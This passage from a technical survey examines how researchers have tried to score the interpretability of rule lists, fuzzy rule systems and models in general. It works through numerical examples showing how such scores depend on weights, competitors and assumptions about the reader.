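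The task on three further data sets was to assign a category. CART scored highest on white wine quality (0.71) and forest type (0.79), and RIPPER scored highest on speakers' accents (0.77). A third algorithm, PART, came last on all three. Stability was 0.95 or higher in every case, so it barely affected the ranking.

### Accuracy, stability and the choice of weights

Suppose the bank opens a branch in a city where its rule list predicts repayment poorly. Predictivity falls, and so does the interpretability score, although the list is unchanged and clerks can follow it as easily as before. Bénard and colleagues include accuracy because a model that always returns the average is simple and stable but usually useless. That is a good reason to want a model to be accurate as well as interpretable, but it doesn't justify counting accuracy as part of interpretability.

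The weighted sum doesn't exclude useless models either. An algorithm that always finds the same single rule, and predicts hardly better than always predicting the average, would have predictivity near 0 and score 1 on the other two parts. Its total would be about 0.67, higher than SIRUS's on the ozone or computer data. On the wine data, CART's total was 0.71 even though its predictivity was only 0.13. SIRUS likewise got its two highest totals on the student and abalone data, where its predictivity was lowest.

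Stability raises a different problem because it is a property of the algorithm rather than the rule list. Two algorithms could produce the same list from the bank's records, but only one might produce it again from a second sample. That algorithm's list would then be scored as more interpretable, even though the two lists are identical. If the bank's managers had written the list themselves, it would have no stability score.

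Bénard and colleagues have a reply that applies to some readers of a model, such as engineers who study it to learn what causes defects in a manufacturing process. Removing 2 or 3 percent of the data can change the structure of a decision tree considerably, and engineers who read an unstable model get a "partial and arbitrary analysis" of the process. Stability matters to them because they want to understand the process, but it is irrelevant to a clerk or a rejected applicant who needs to know what this particular model does. Räz drew the same distinction between understanding a model and knowing whether it is true of the world.

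Even for the engineers, the Dice-Sørensen index may be the wrong measure, because it compares the wording of rules. A rule about debt and a rule about income might pick out nearly the same people and still count as different. *GuideR* (2018) instead compares rule sets by the examples they cover. It takes pairs of examples and checks whether both rule sets, or neither, have a single rule that covers both examples. Margot and Luta suggest this kind of comparison as an alternative to their own.

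The analyst also has to choose the weights. The table below uses Margot and Luta's figures for the computer data. The last column shows the totals recalculated with a weight of one half for predictivity and one quarter for each of the other two parts.

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Equal weights | Predictivity at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
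| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Node Harvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Covering algorithm | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

With equal weights, SIRUS ranks first on this data set and RuleFit ranks last by a wide margin. With the new weights, Node Harvest ranks first and SIRUS falls to last, just below RuleFit. SIRUS ranks first on the other five data sets under both sets of weights, so those results are less sensitive to the choice of weights. Removing predictivity from the score also leaves SIRUS first on all six data sets, but the covering algorithm overtakes the regression tree for second place on the car and Boston data.

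### How a new competitor can reverse a ranking

Simplicity depends on the shortest model in the comparison, so a model's total can change when somebody adds a competitor. Suppose an analyst gives the three parts equal weight and compares two models:

- Model A has predictivity 0.8, stability 0.5 and a length of 20 conditions.
- Model B has predictivity 0.5, stability 0.5 and a length of 10 conditions.

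The shortest length is 10, so A's simplicity is 0.5 and B's is 1. A scores (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.60 and B scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67, so B is more interpretable by this measure.

Now the analyst adds a third model with only two conditions. A's simplicity falls to 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 and B's falls to 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. A scores 0.47 and B scores 0.40, so A now ranks as more interpretable than B, though neither model has changed. The new model reduced B's lead in simplicity from 0.5 to 0.1, while A's lead in predictivity stayed at 0.3. The new model can have this effect even if its predictions are worthless.

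The same thing can happen with real results. On the computer data, Node Harvest scored 0.56 overall and the regression tree 0.52. The covering algorithm usually produced the shortest model there, and without it the other models' lengths would be compared with SIRUS's. Dividing the other simplicity scores by SIRUS's 0.25 raises the regression tree's to 0.56 and Node Harvest's to 0.16. The tree then has the higher overall score, about 0.66 to 0.60. The recalculated figures are approximate because they start from rounded scores.

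Margot and Luta state that their scores are valid only within the set of algorithms being compared. An analyst therefore cannot compare SIRUS's 0.69 on the car data with a score from another study, or use the formula to decide whether a single model is interpretable enough. The reversal shows that even the order of two models depends on which others are in the comparison. A fixed reference length, such as ten conditions, would prevent this, but the analyst would have to justify the chosen length.

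### Revisions since 2024

Later researchers have changed both the parts of such scores and how those parts are combined. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) gives a stability value to each rule instead of to the algorithm. A rule gets a high value if many other rules in the same random forest share its conditions. Researchers can then favor stable rules while building a model, although the value depends on a forest that the model's reader never sees.

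Liu and Mazumder keep the Dice-Sørensen index but average it over many resamplings of the data. Their method, MOSS, fixes a maximum number of rules and computes the best available trade-offs between accuracy and stability, instead of using a weighted sum. The user can see how much of one they would give up to gain more of the other, and can choose without anyone having to specify how much accuracy a gain in stability is worth. In one example, they built sets of nine rules from five different splits of a data set and measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than predicting the average. SIRUS found two rules that recurred in every split, with an average R² of 0.74. RuleFit reached 0.85, but none of its rules recurred in every split. MOSS found four that did and reached 0.83.

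*SR4-Fit* (Murali Krishnan and Hougen, February 2026) added a fourth part, the number of conditions per rule, to the Margot and Luta score and weighted all four parts equally. In a longer version that September, Murali Krishnan and Hougen kept the four-part score and added the Rule Understandability Score, which leaves out accuracy. They plot this new score against accuracy, which addresses the objection that accuracy isn't interpretability.

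The new score is the average of three scores, for stability, for having few rules and for having short rules. The last two are rescaled so that the best model in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. As a result, the new score can favour a model that few people would prefer to read. On a breast cancer data set, a random forest averaged 104 rules with two conditions each, and a decision tree averaged nine rules with 3.4 conditions each. The forest had the most rules and the shortest ones, so it gets 0 and 1, while the tree gets 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, so the difference between the models comes from stability, which was 0.33 for the forest and 0.06 for the tree. The forest therefore scores 0.44 and the tree 0.35, although the forest has about 208 conditions in all and the tree about 31. Murali Krishnan and Hougen's own averages over six classification data sets also favour the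 forest, with 0.48 against 0.32 for the tree.

The rescaling also makes each algorithm's score depend on the other algorithms in the comparison, as in Margot and Luta's formula. SR4-Fit (Murali Krishnan and Hougen's algorithm) and RuleFit scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on tasks that involved predicting quantities, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 on classification. Murali Krishnan and Hougen attribute the difference to the random forest, which did much worse on quantities, with thousands of long rules, and so raised the other algorithms' scores.

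Some results of their four-part score are hard to reconcile with its definition. On a computer-performance data set, the highest score, 0.56, went to a forest of about 4,166 rules that was the worst of the four models on stability, number of rules and conditions per rule. If the rescaling had compared the four models with one another, the forest could have scored no more than about 0.25. On the abalone data, SR4-Fit and RuleFit both averaged about 16 rules with two conditions each and a stability of 0.50, but they scored 0.14 and 0.48. Accuracy makes up only a quarter of the total, so it can't explain a gap that large. One possible explanation is that the rescaling compared each algorithm's 30 trials with one another, which would remove most of the differences in size between algorithms.

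Stability figures can also differ between studies. For decision trees on ozone data, Margot and Luta report a stability of 1.0, while Murali Krishnan and Hougen report 0.05. Margot and Luta's bins may account for much of the difference, since trees with slightly different thresholds count as identical after binning. Tree size also affects stability. On the car data, Murali Krishnan and Hougen's trees shrank to a single rule that was the same in all 30 trials, so their stability was perfect.

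Murali Krishnan and Hougen calculate both scores only for rule-based models because, they say, other models have no rules to count. They therefore leave out logistic regression, and also XGBoost, which they class as a black box. But XGBoost builds its predictions from decision trees, so they could have extracted rules from those trees as they did from the random forest.

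## Scores for fuzzy rule systems

The bank's second rule has a sharp threshold. If two applicants have new jobs and no missed payments, the one with a debt figure of 40 gets a loan and the one with 41 doesn't. Fuzzy rule systems replace such thresholds with gradual categories that have ordinary names, such as "high debt". Rules in everyday words look easy to understand, which has long been the main selling point of fuzzy systems. Researchers who tried to measure that advantage soon had to ask whether the words in a rule mean what a reader takes them to mean.

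### How a fuzzy rule works

A fuzzy set is a category that things can belong to partly. The degree of membership, a number from 0 to 1, states how far something belongs. Suppose a heating controller describes the temperature of a room with three words, which fuzzy researchers call linguistic terms:

- "Cold" has a degree of 1 at 10°C and below, and falls steadily to 0 at 20°C.
- "Mild" rises from 0 at 10°C to 1 at 20°C, then falls back to 0 at 30°C.
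- "Hot" stays at 0 up to 20°C, then rises to 1 at 30°C and above.

The three sets form a fuzzy partition of the temperature scale. At 18°C, the room is cold to degree 0.2 and mild to degree 0.8. The partition is "strong" because the degrees add up to 1 at every temperature.

One of the controller's rules might be "if the room is cold, run the heater at 80 percent". At 18°C this rule applies, or "fires", to degree 0.2. Another rule, "if the room is mild, run the heater at 20 percent", fires to degree 0.8. Fuzzy systems commonly average the rules' outputs in proportion to how strongly each rule fires, as *FRULER* (Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín, 2015) does. That gives 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 percent, and the heater turns down gradually as the room warms. A rule with several conditions usually fires to the degree of its least satisfied condition.

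A computer can also choose the sets. Suppose it adjusts them to fit records of past heater settings, so that "cold" now has a degree of 1 up to 22°C, "mild" peaks at 25°C and "hot" reaches 1 at 28°C. The wording of the rules stays the same, but the heater now runs at 80 percent at 22°C, which few people would call cold. Bodenhofer and Bauer, quoted by Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014), define interpretability as the possibility of estimating how a system behaves by reading its rules alone. By that definition the controller has become less interpretable, although it has the same number of rules and conditions.

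### Complexity and meaning

*Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorts proposed measures by whether they concern complexity or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rules or to the fuzzy partition.

| | Rules | Fuzzy partition |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of fuzzy sets, number of input variables |
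| Meaning | Consistency, rules that fire at the same time, transparency of rule structure, cointension | Coverage, normalization, distinguishability, complementarity, relative measures |

The complexity measures are counts, as they are for ordinary rule sets. Gacto and colleagues consider the number of conditions a more complete measure than the number of rules.

One measure of meaning is consistency, which requires rules with similar conditions to have similar conclusions. Another is the number of rules that fire at the same time, because a reader has to combine them to explain an output. In the heating controller, two rules fire at 18°C. In a system with four inputs, where each input value belongs to two sets and every combination has a rule, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules can fire at once. A third measure is whether the system uses rule weights, which give some rules more influence than others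 and make the structure less transparent.

Coverage requires every value to belong to at least one set in the partition. If "cold" ended at 15°C and "mild" began at 17°C, no word would describe a room at 16°C. Normalization requires each set to have at least one value that belongs to it fully. Distinguishability requires the sets to be far enough apart that each word has its own clear meaning, and complementarity requires the degrees of membership at each value to add up to about 1. These requirements can conflict, because moving sets apart makes them easier to distinguish but can leave some values uncovered.

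The heating controller's adjusted sets still satisfy coverage, normalization and complementarity, and their peaks are three degrees apart. These measures test whether the sets could stand for some series of words, and "warm", "warmer" and "warmest" would fit the adjusted sets well. Bodenhofer and Bauer's formal account also requires relations among the words to hold among the sets, so "cold" must come before "mild" on the scale. This requirement would rule out a partition with the labels "cold" and "hot" swapped, but not one whose sets had all shifted upward.

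Relative measures can detect the shift because they compare the sets with a partition that somebody has already accepted. Galende and colleagues explain one such measure, the GM3M index, which is the cube root of the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers measure how little the peaks of the sets have moved, how well the sets have kept their shape, and how much of their original area they still share. Suppose a designer lets the peak of "mild" move by at most 5 degrees either way from 20°C, and the computer moves it to 23°C. The move uses 3/5 of the allowance, so the first number is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, provided no other set has moved further. If the other two numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the index is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6.

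If the starting partition records what a particular user means by each word, one of the formula's inputs is a description of that user. Without such a record, researchers usually start with evenly spaced sets, so a partition scores higher the closer it stays to an arbitrary choice. *HILK++* (Alonso and Magdalena, 2010) gives the example of a temperature scale from 20 to 40 degrees. Three evenly spaced terms would peak at 20, 30 and 40, but the familiar value for human bodies is 37. Moving a peak there would make the partition more meaningful but lower its GM3M score.

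Gacto and colleagues found that researchers widely accepted the counts but had not agreed on any measure of meaning. Galende and colleagues summarise the review as showing that no single measure covers interpretability, even for fuzzy systems whose rules share one vocabulary, and that a good assessment needs measures from all four cells of the table.

### Nauck's index

Nauck (2003), in *Measuring interpretability in rule-based classification systems*, observed that people promoted fuzzy systems as interpretable but usually compared them with other methods on accuracy alone. He had proposed an index for systems that sort cases into classes, which Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues, in *Interpretability Indices for Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, set out in full:

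index = complexity × coverage × partition

Complexity is the number of classes divided by the total number of conditions in the rules. The partition term is 1 ÷ (number of fuzzy sets − 1), averaged over the inputs. Coverage at each value of an input depends on *s*, the sum of the membership degrees at that value. It is *s* if *s* is 1 or less, and (*p* − *s*) ÷ (*p* − 1) if *s* is above 1, where *p* is the number of sets. The coverage term is the average over all values and inputs. It equals 1 for a strong partition and drops if the sets leave gaps or overlap too much.

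For example, a system with two classes, four rules of two conditions each, and three terms for each input in a strong partition has a complexity of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, a coverage of 1 and a partition term of 1 ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.5. Its index is 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125, on a scale where values near 1 indicate high interpretability.

If the designer drops the middle term from each input and keeps the partition strong, the partition term rises to 1 and the index doubles to 0.25. Halving the number of conditions would also double the index. Nauck's formula thus fixes how much a smaller vocabulary counts relative to fewer conditions, and this weighting is hard to defend. Alonso and Magdalena report that psychologists recommend an odd number of terms because people find it easier to reason around a central one, but the index gives "cold" and "hot" a higher score than "cold", "mild" and "hot". The index also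 doesn't depend on where the sets lie, so the heating controller's original and adjusted partitions get the same score, as would a partition with its labels swapped.

Nauck noted that the index applies to any rule system that partitions its variables with sets, fuzzy or not. An ordinary condition such as "*m* is 3 or more" is a set whose degrees are all 0 or 1. Each input in the bank's tree has two such sets, so coverage and the partition term are both 1. The tree has nine conditions and scores 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22, while the rule list has three and scores 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. An even shorter list, "if *m* is 3 or more, reject; otherwise, approve", would score 2, well above the intended maximum, because "otherwise" adds a class without adding a condition.

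Razak and colleagues apply the index to two standard examples. The first uses three rules to set a restaurant tip based on the quality of the service, and it scores 0.5. The second balances a seesaw with a moving cart. It has four inputs with three terms each, so it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. These contain 324 conditions, and the system scores 0.011.

Splitting the seesaw system into three smaller ones reduces the total to 27 rules. Two of them each turn a pair of inputs into an intermediate quantity, and the third turns those two quantities into an action. All three have nine rules with two conditions each, but the third scores 0.194 and the others score 0.083. The third scores higher because it has seven output terms instead of three, and the formula divides the number of output terms by the number of conditions. Razak and colleagues combine the three scores in a weighted average of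 0.120, about eleven times the score of the undivided system. Linking the same three systems in a chain lowers the average to 0.102, because the weights depend on the number of layers.

Averaging overstates the interpretability of a divided system, because adding subsystems of the same quality barely changes the average. Nauck's formula applied to all 27 rules at once would give 7 ÷ 54 × 0.5, or about 0.065. The intermediate quantities also have no everyday names, so a rule that calls one of them "high" is as hard to interpret as the hidden nodes of the bank's network. Razak and colleagues say they don't know whether people find more layers easier to read than more rules, and call for tests with users.

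### Alonso's indices and the web poll

Alonso and co-authors built on Nauck's index by designing an index that is itself a fuzzy system. According to Razak and colleagues, it starts from six quantities: the number of rules, the total number of inputs the rules use, the numbers of rules with one input, with two, and with three or more, and the average number of terms per input. Four linked sets of rules then turn these into a score. The first estimates the size of the rule base, the second estimates its complexity, the third combines those two estimates, and the fourth takes the number of terms into account. The designers' judgements are easier to inspect in this index than in Nauck's formula because the designers wrote them as rules.

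The tipping rules score 0.647 on this index and the 81 seesaw rules score 0.241. Nauck's index ranks the two systems in the same order, but the ratio between their scores is more than 40 to 1 there and less than 3 to 1 here. Neither ratio has an obvious meaning. The smaller systems in the divided seesaw are identical in all six quantities, but one scores 0.605 and the others 0.493, so the calculation must have used something else as well, perhaps the number of output terms.

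In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) ran a web poll to test whether the most widely used of such indices match people's judgements. The answers varied greatly, though some groups of respondents shared preferences. The researchers concluded that a single numerical index would not be enough and that an index should adapt to the problem and the user.

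Two findings from the poll went into the index that Alonso and Magdalena proposed the following year in *HILK++*. People usually preferred rules without "not", and the complexity they perceived did not rise in a straight line with the number of conditions. The new index therefore multiplies the complexities of the conditions within each rule, then adds up the rules:

complexity of a condition = 2 − (terms the condition allows ÷ terms available)

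If an input has five terms, from "very low" to "very high", the condition "high" has a complexity of 2 − 1/5 = 1.8. A rule's score is the product of its conditions' complexities, so rules with one, two and three such conditions score 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83. An input that the rule ignores counts as allowing all five terms, so its complexity is 2 − 5/5 = 1 and it doesn't change the score.

Alonso and Magdalena use the index to guide a computer as it simplifies a system. In one of their examples, five rules have two simple conditions each, so each rule scores 3.24 and the total is 5 × 3.24 = 16.2. Two of the rules differ only in whether an input must be "high" or "very high", so the computer merges them into one rule with the condition "high or very high", whose complexity is 2 − 2/5 = 1.6. It merges another pair in the same way. The three remaining rules score 2.88, 2.88 and 3.24, for a total of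 9.

The rule for "not" seems to contain an error. "Not low" allows the same four terms as "very low or medium or high or very high", which has a complexity of 2 − 4/5 = 1.2. Alonso and Magdalena intend to penalise "not", but their stated rule counts "not low" as 4.5 terms, which lowers its complexity to 1.1. Counting it as 3.5 terms would raise the complexity to 1.3 and match what people said in the poll.

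The poll also led to *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, which describes a framework for building a different index for each problem. The framework arranges the aspects of interpretability in a hierarchy and combines them according to users' preferences. Such an index can fit its users better than a fixed formula, but scores from two groups of users aren't comparable, even for the same system.

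### Testing whether rules obey the reader's logic

Corrado Mencar and co-authors take a different approach to meaning, based on "cointension", a relation between two concepts that refer to almost the same things. They count a rule base as comprehensible if its rules, as the computer applies them, mean nearly what a person takes them to mean. Gacto and colleagues instead use the word for the closeness between a model and the process it represents.

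Nobody can read a person's concepts directly, so Mencar and co-authors test only whether fuzzy rules behave like the statements in ordinary logic that they resemble. A reader will expect "and", "or" and "not" to work as they do in ordinary logic. The researcher therefore rewrites the rules in ways that ordinary logic permits and checks whether the system still gives the same answers.

Suppose a controller follows whichever of these rules fires most strongly:

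- If the room is cold and humid, turn the heater on.
- If the room is cold and not humid, turn the heater on.
- If electricity is expensive, leave the heater off.

Any reader would conclude that humidity is irrelevant and shorten the first two rules to "if the room is cold, turn the heater on". Suppose the room is cold to degree 0.9 and humid to degree 0.5, and electricity is expensive to degree 0.6. "Not humid" is then true to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so each of the first two rules fires to degree 0.5. The third rule fires to degree 0.6, which is higher, so the heater stays off. The shortened rule would fire to degree 0.9 and turn it on. If such cases are common, a person who reasons sensibly from the rules will often predict the wrong output.

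This test finds a fault that Nauck's index would miss, because both versions of the rules can be short and have strong partitions. But it covers only the logical words, so the heating controller that treats 22°C as cold could still pass. Ordinary logic doesn't determine which temperatures count as cold. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* compared an index based on this test with the average number of rules that fire together. Minimising the number of rules that fire also minimised the logic index, so the two may partly measure the same thing.

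### Hüllermeier's critique and the replies

*From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (Hüllermeier, 2017) called the interpretability of fuzzy systems a myth, at least for those learned from data. Hüllermeier argued that current methods produced models no easier to understand than other kinds, and often harder. An expert who writes a fuzzy system knows what the words in it mean because she chose them, an advantage that someone given a system learned from data doesn't have.

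His example of the older approach comes from the textile industry, where an expert wrote eight rules that use temperature, time and dye concentration to predict how strongly a dye will colour polyester. Even eight rules take some care to read, because two of them can conflict. One predicts a high colour yield whenever the temperature is medium and the concentration is high, while another predicts a medium yield for the same combination if the time is low. Both apply to a short dyeing, so the reader needs to know how the system resolves the conflict. If the partitions are strong and contain only the words in the rules, Nauck's index is about 0.20, and it would stay the same if the expert removed the conflict by changing "medium" to "high".

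Learned systems are usually much larger. Hüllermeier points out that each rule covers only a small region of the possible inputs, so the number of rules tends to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input has three terms, three inputs have 27 combinations of terms and ten inputs have 59,049. The rules also interact, and they may have weights or a complicated procedure for combining their outputs. Splitting the system into layers can reduce the number of rules, but Hüllermeier warns that it may make the system even harder to interpret.

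He also doubts that the names given to learned sets describe them accurately. The computer places the sets where they improve predictions, and a few unusual cases in the data can move them. Designers must then decide what to show the user. The exact membership functions may give the user too much technical detail, while words alone are informative only if they fit the sets and different readers understand them in the same way.

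Researchers who study fuzzy systems had already conceded much of this. Alonso and Magdalena warned in *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011) that fuzzy logic doesn't guarantee interpretability and that a carelessly designed fuzzy system can become a black box. In *FINGRAMS* (2013), Pancho, Alonso and colleagues called for rejecting claims that a fuzzy system is more interpretable than a neural network merely because it is fuzzy. They also wrote that finding a universal index "seems to be an impossible mission" because interpretability is so subjective. They wanted objective measures for comparing systems fairly, and adjustable ones for fitting a system to its users.

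Researchers still disagree about whether careful design can solve the problem. *HILK++* limits each input to nine terms, makes all the rules share the same sets, and lets the computer move the sets only in ways that keep the partition strong. Alonso and Magdalena still ask an expert to confirm at the end that the words suit the sets. This answers Hüllermeier's doubts about labels reasonably well, but it relies on a person to check what the formulas can't. *FINGRAMS* addresses interactions between rules with a diagram in which each rule is a point and lines connect rules that fire together. Pancho and colleagues admit that difficult problems can require a huge number of rules even with careful design.

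*FRULER* offers evidence that fuzzy rules can share a vocabulary without losing accuracy. Some fuzzy systems give each rule its own fuzzy sets, which usually improves predictions but means that "high" in one rule differs from "high" in another. Rodríguez-Fdez and colleagues make all the rules share their sets, and report that their models were the simplest and most accurate overall on 28 data sets, even compared with systems whose rules don't share sets. However, their rules output a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a word, which they acknowledge is harder to follow in natural language. They judge simplicity by the models' structure, so their results don't address Hüllermeier's complaint that people take the clarity of rules for granted.

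*Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* later proposed judging a system by how the meanings of its parts relate to structures in the world. Earlier studies had focused on the relation between the system and its user.

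## General definitions that depend on the reader

Most arguments against a universal definition start from differences between readers. A definition can allow for these by taking the reader as an input, just as a formula for a drug dose takes the patient's weight. Researchers have proposed several definitions of this kind since 2017.

### Interpretability as successful teaching

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, define interpretability relative to a "target model", their term for whoever or whatever receives the information. The target can be a person, or a simple computer model such as a linear score. A procedure gives the target some information, and the researcher compares the target's errors on a task before and after. The procedure is δ-interpretable for that target if

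error after ≤ δ × error before

A δ of 1 means the information made no difference, and a δ close to 0 means it removed nearly all of the target's errors.

Their running example is predicting health-care costs for members of an insurance scheme, using two models built by Chang and Weiner. The target model was linear and sorted diagnoses into 32 groups. Its average error was 103.64 percent of the average cost. The other model was more complex and used 264 groups. Chang and Weiner added 19 of these finer groups to the linear model, which reduced its error to 95.83 percent. That gives δ = 95.83 ÷ 103.64 = 0.925.

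The target can also be human. Dhurandhar and colleagues showed an engineer at a semiconductor plant a list of at most four rules about measurements from the production line. The engineer traced a problem to some gas flows and fixed it, and the share of wafers outside specification fell from 20 to 19 percent, so δ is 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95.

A longer version of the paper, *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), compares the researcher to a parent who judges a teacher by testing the child before and after a lesson, without having to ask whether the lesson made sense. If the child does worse afterwards, δ is above 1 and the teacher was "interpretable but bad". The lesson also has to suit the student. A linear model can use new inputs or different weights, but it can't use information about how two inputs interact. In experiments with handwritten digits, the most complex model was not always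 the best teacher for a simple one.

This definition's weakness is that it measures how much a model helps someone, which can differ from how well they understand it. Suppose a new loan officer misjudges 20 percent of applicants before reading the bank's rule list and 15 percent afterwards, so the list has a δ of 0.75 for her. A colleague who already knows the rules misjudges 15 percent both before and after reading them, so the list has a δ of 1 for him, although he understands it at least as well. As with Margot and Luta's score, a clear model also scores worse if it predicts badly. Dhurandhar and colleagues deliberately tie interpretability to a task. They argue that otherwise anything a person can put into words would count as an explanation of everything else.

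The definition also requires the target to stay in the same class of models after the lesson. This is easy to check for a linear score, which must still be linear, but nobody knows what class of models a human belongs to. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* closes by suggesting approximating people with models that use at most seven pieces of information, then allowing for experts, who can take in more detail.

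### Two routes to the same answer

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues examine whether the reader can predict the model, instead of whether the reader gets better at a task. They compare two routes from an input to an answer. One runs the model and translates its output into the reader's terms. The other translates the input into the reader's terms and lets the reader work out the answer. The model is interpretable to that reader if both routes always give the same result. With *f* for the model, *h* for the reader's reasoning and τ for the translation, the condition is

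τ(*f*(*x*)) = *h*(τ(*x*)) for every input *x*

They call this inference equivariance. It turns the informal idea that a user can "predict the method's results" into an equation.

One example is a model that receives two numbers about a picture of a zero or a one. Nobody has told the reader what the numbers mean, so the reader guesses that *x*₁ = 1 means "the digit is a one", that *x*₂ = 1 means "red", and that an output of 1 means "even".

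| Picture | Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Model's output, translated | Input, translated | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | (0, 1) | 1, "even" | not a one, red | "even" |
| Black zero | (0, 0) | 1, "even" | not a one, not red | "even" |
| Black one | (1, 0) | 0, "odd" | a one, not red | "odd" |

The two routes agree in every row. They would disagree if the reader translated both values of *x*₁ as "a one", because the reader would then call the zeros odd. But agreement in three rows doesn't establish the condition, which covers every possible input. For a red one, the reader would answer "odd", and the model might still return 1.

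The idea builds on *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), in which Marconato, Passerini and Teso included the human observer in their mathematics. They defined when a machine's concepts align with a person's, and showed that it isn't enough for each of the machine's variables to track a separate property. For instance, a variable might respond only to colour and still group colours in a way that matches none of the reader's words.

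Barbiero and colleagues allow for degrees of interpretability, since the routes may agree on some inputs and not others. How much they agree depends on which inputs one counts. The clerk described earlier, for instance, looked only at the debt figure and was almost always right. If the bank records at most five missed payments, there are 6 × 101 × 2 = 1,212 possible applicants, and the rule "reject if *d* is above 40" gives the right answer for 786 of them. The clerk could therefore be right about nearly all actual applicants but only 65 percent of possible ones.

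### Unlimited translations and endless checks

According to Barbiero and colleagues, any function is interpretable in principle, because some combination of translation and reader will make the two routes agree. This is a weak sense of "interpretable". Suppose somebody runs the bank's network in advance and translates each applicant as "good" if the network approves them and "bad" if it doesn't. The reader only has to answer "approve" on hearing "good" and "reject" on hearing "bad". The routes agree for every applicant because the translation already contains the network's decision, but the reader learns nothing about missed payments or debt.

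*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers translate the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables, change one variable, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would. If the translation can take any form, every algorithm matches every network perfectly under mild conditions. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, such as linear ones, but they then need a reason to believe that the network stores information in that form.

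Checking the condition is also hard. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* points out that a model with *n* yes-or-no inputs has 2^*n* possible combinations of input values. A 10-by-10 picture of black or white pixels has 100 such inputs, and so 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Analysing a model can replace checking every case. For the bank's network, a few divisions were enough to prove that it agrees with its rule list for every applicant. The exponential number of checks is needed for models whose workings are hidden or too complicated for such a proof, and people most want a definition for those models.

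### Four symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues responded to these difficulties by adding conditions. They treat the ability to predict a model as necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. They define an interpretable model as one that satisfies four "symmetries", each of which requires something to stay the same under a change. Inference equivariance requires the answer to stay the same when the reader switches routes. The other three are information invariance, concept-closure invariance and structural invariance.

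Information invariance reduces the number of checks needed. It requires a much shorter description of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. The bank's rules depend only on whether *m* is 3 or more, whether *d* is above 40, and whether *t* is 1. Those three facts have eight combinations, so eight checks can replace 1,212. For an image of a digit, the shorter description might be the digit and its colour. The reader still has to trust whatever turns the pixels into those facts, which in practice is often another neural network.

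Concept-closure invariance requires a translated word to apply to the same objects as the original. In this theory, a concept pairs a set of words with exactly the objects they describe. For example, "black" can be translated as the French "noir" but not as "un" ("one"). In the loan example, "good" meets this condition only if the reader already uses it for exactly the applicants the network approves.

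A sound translation can still confuse the reader, as an example from *Foundations of Interpretable Models* shows. A model has variables with the Latin labels *nulla* ("none") and *unum* ("one"), but it has learned them the wrong way round. If the translation renders *unum* as "zero" and *nulla* as "one", the two routes agree even though both labels are mistranslated, so comparing the routes can't reveal the swap. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add an alignment step, which compares the variables with the reader's own concepts and corrects the labels.

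Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class of functions that the reader can reason about. The example is the model described earlier that gives a high probability only when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". It computes a score,

α(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂) + β

and a standard curve turns the score into a probability. With α = 4 and β = −2, scores of −2 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 12 and 88 percent. The student can use only weighted sums, such as 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 2. The researcher can also add a term that starts above a threshold, here −8 times the larger of 0 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.

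| Inputs | Model's score | Student's score | Researcher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 6 | −2 |

The student gives (1, 1) a probability above 99 percent, but the model gives it 12 percent, and no other weights would match every row. By this definition, the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

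A real student could remember the rule "yes if exactly one is yes". The conclusion that the student fails assumes that this student thinks only in weighted sums, and the theory provides no way to test whether anyone does. The description of the reader must also include a limit on length, because a linear score with ten thousand inputs is still a weighted sum.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that many of the properties on earlier researchers' lists follow from the symmetries. For example, sparsity and modularity are ways to achieve information invariance, and linearity and monotonicity are structures that suit particular readers. This would make the list of properties less arbitrary, but it doesn't determine how to weigh them against each other. They hypothesize that four symmetries are enough, and accept that future research may find properties that need others.

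### The Standard Interpretable Model

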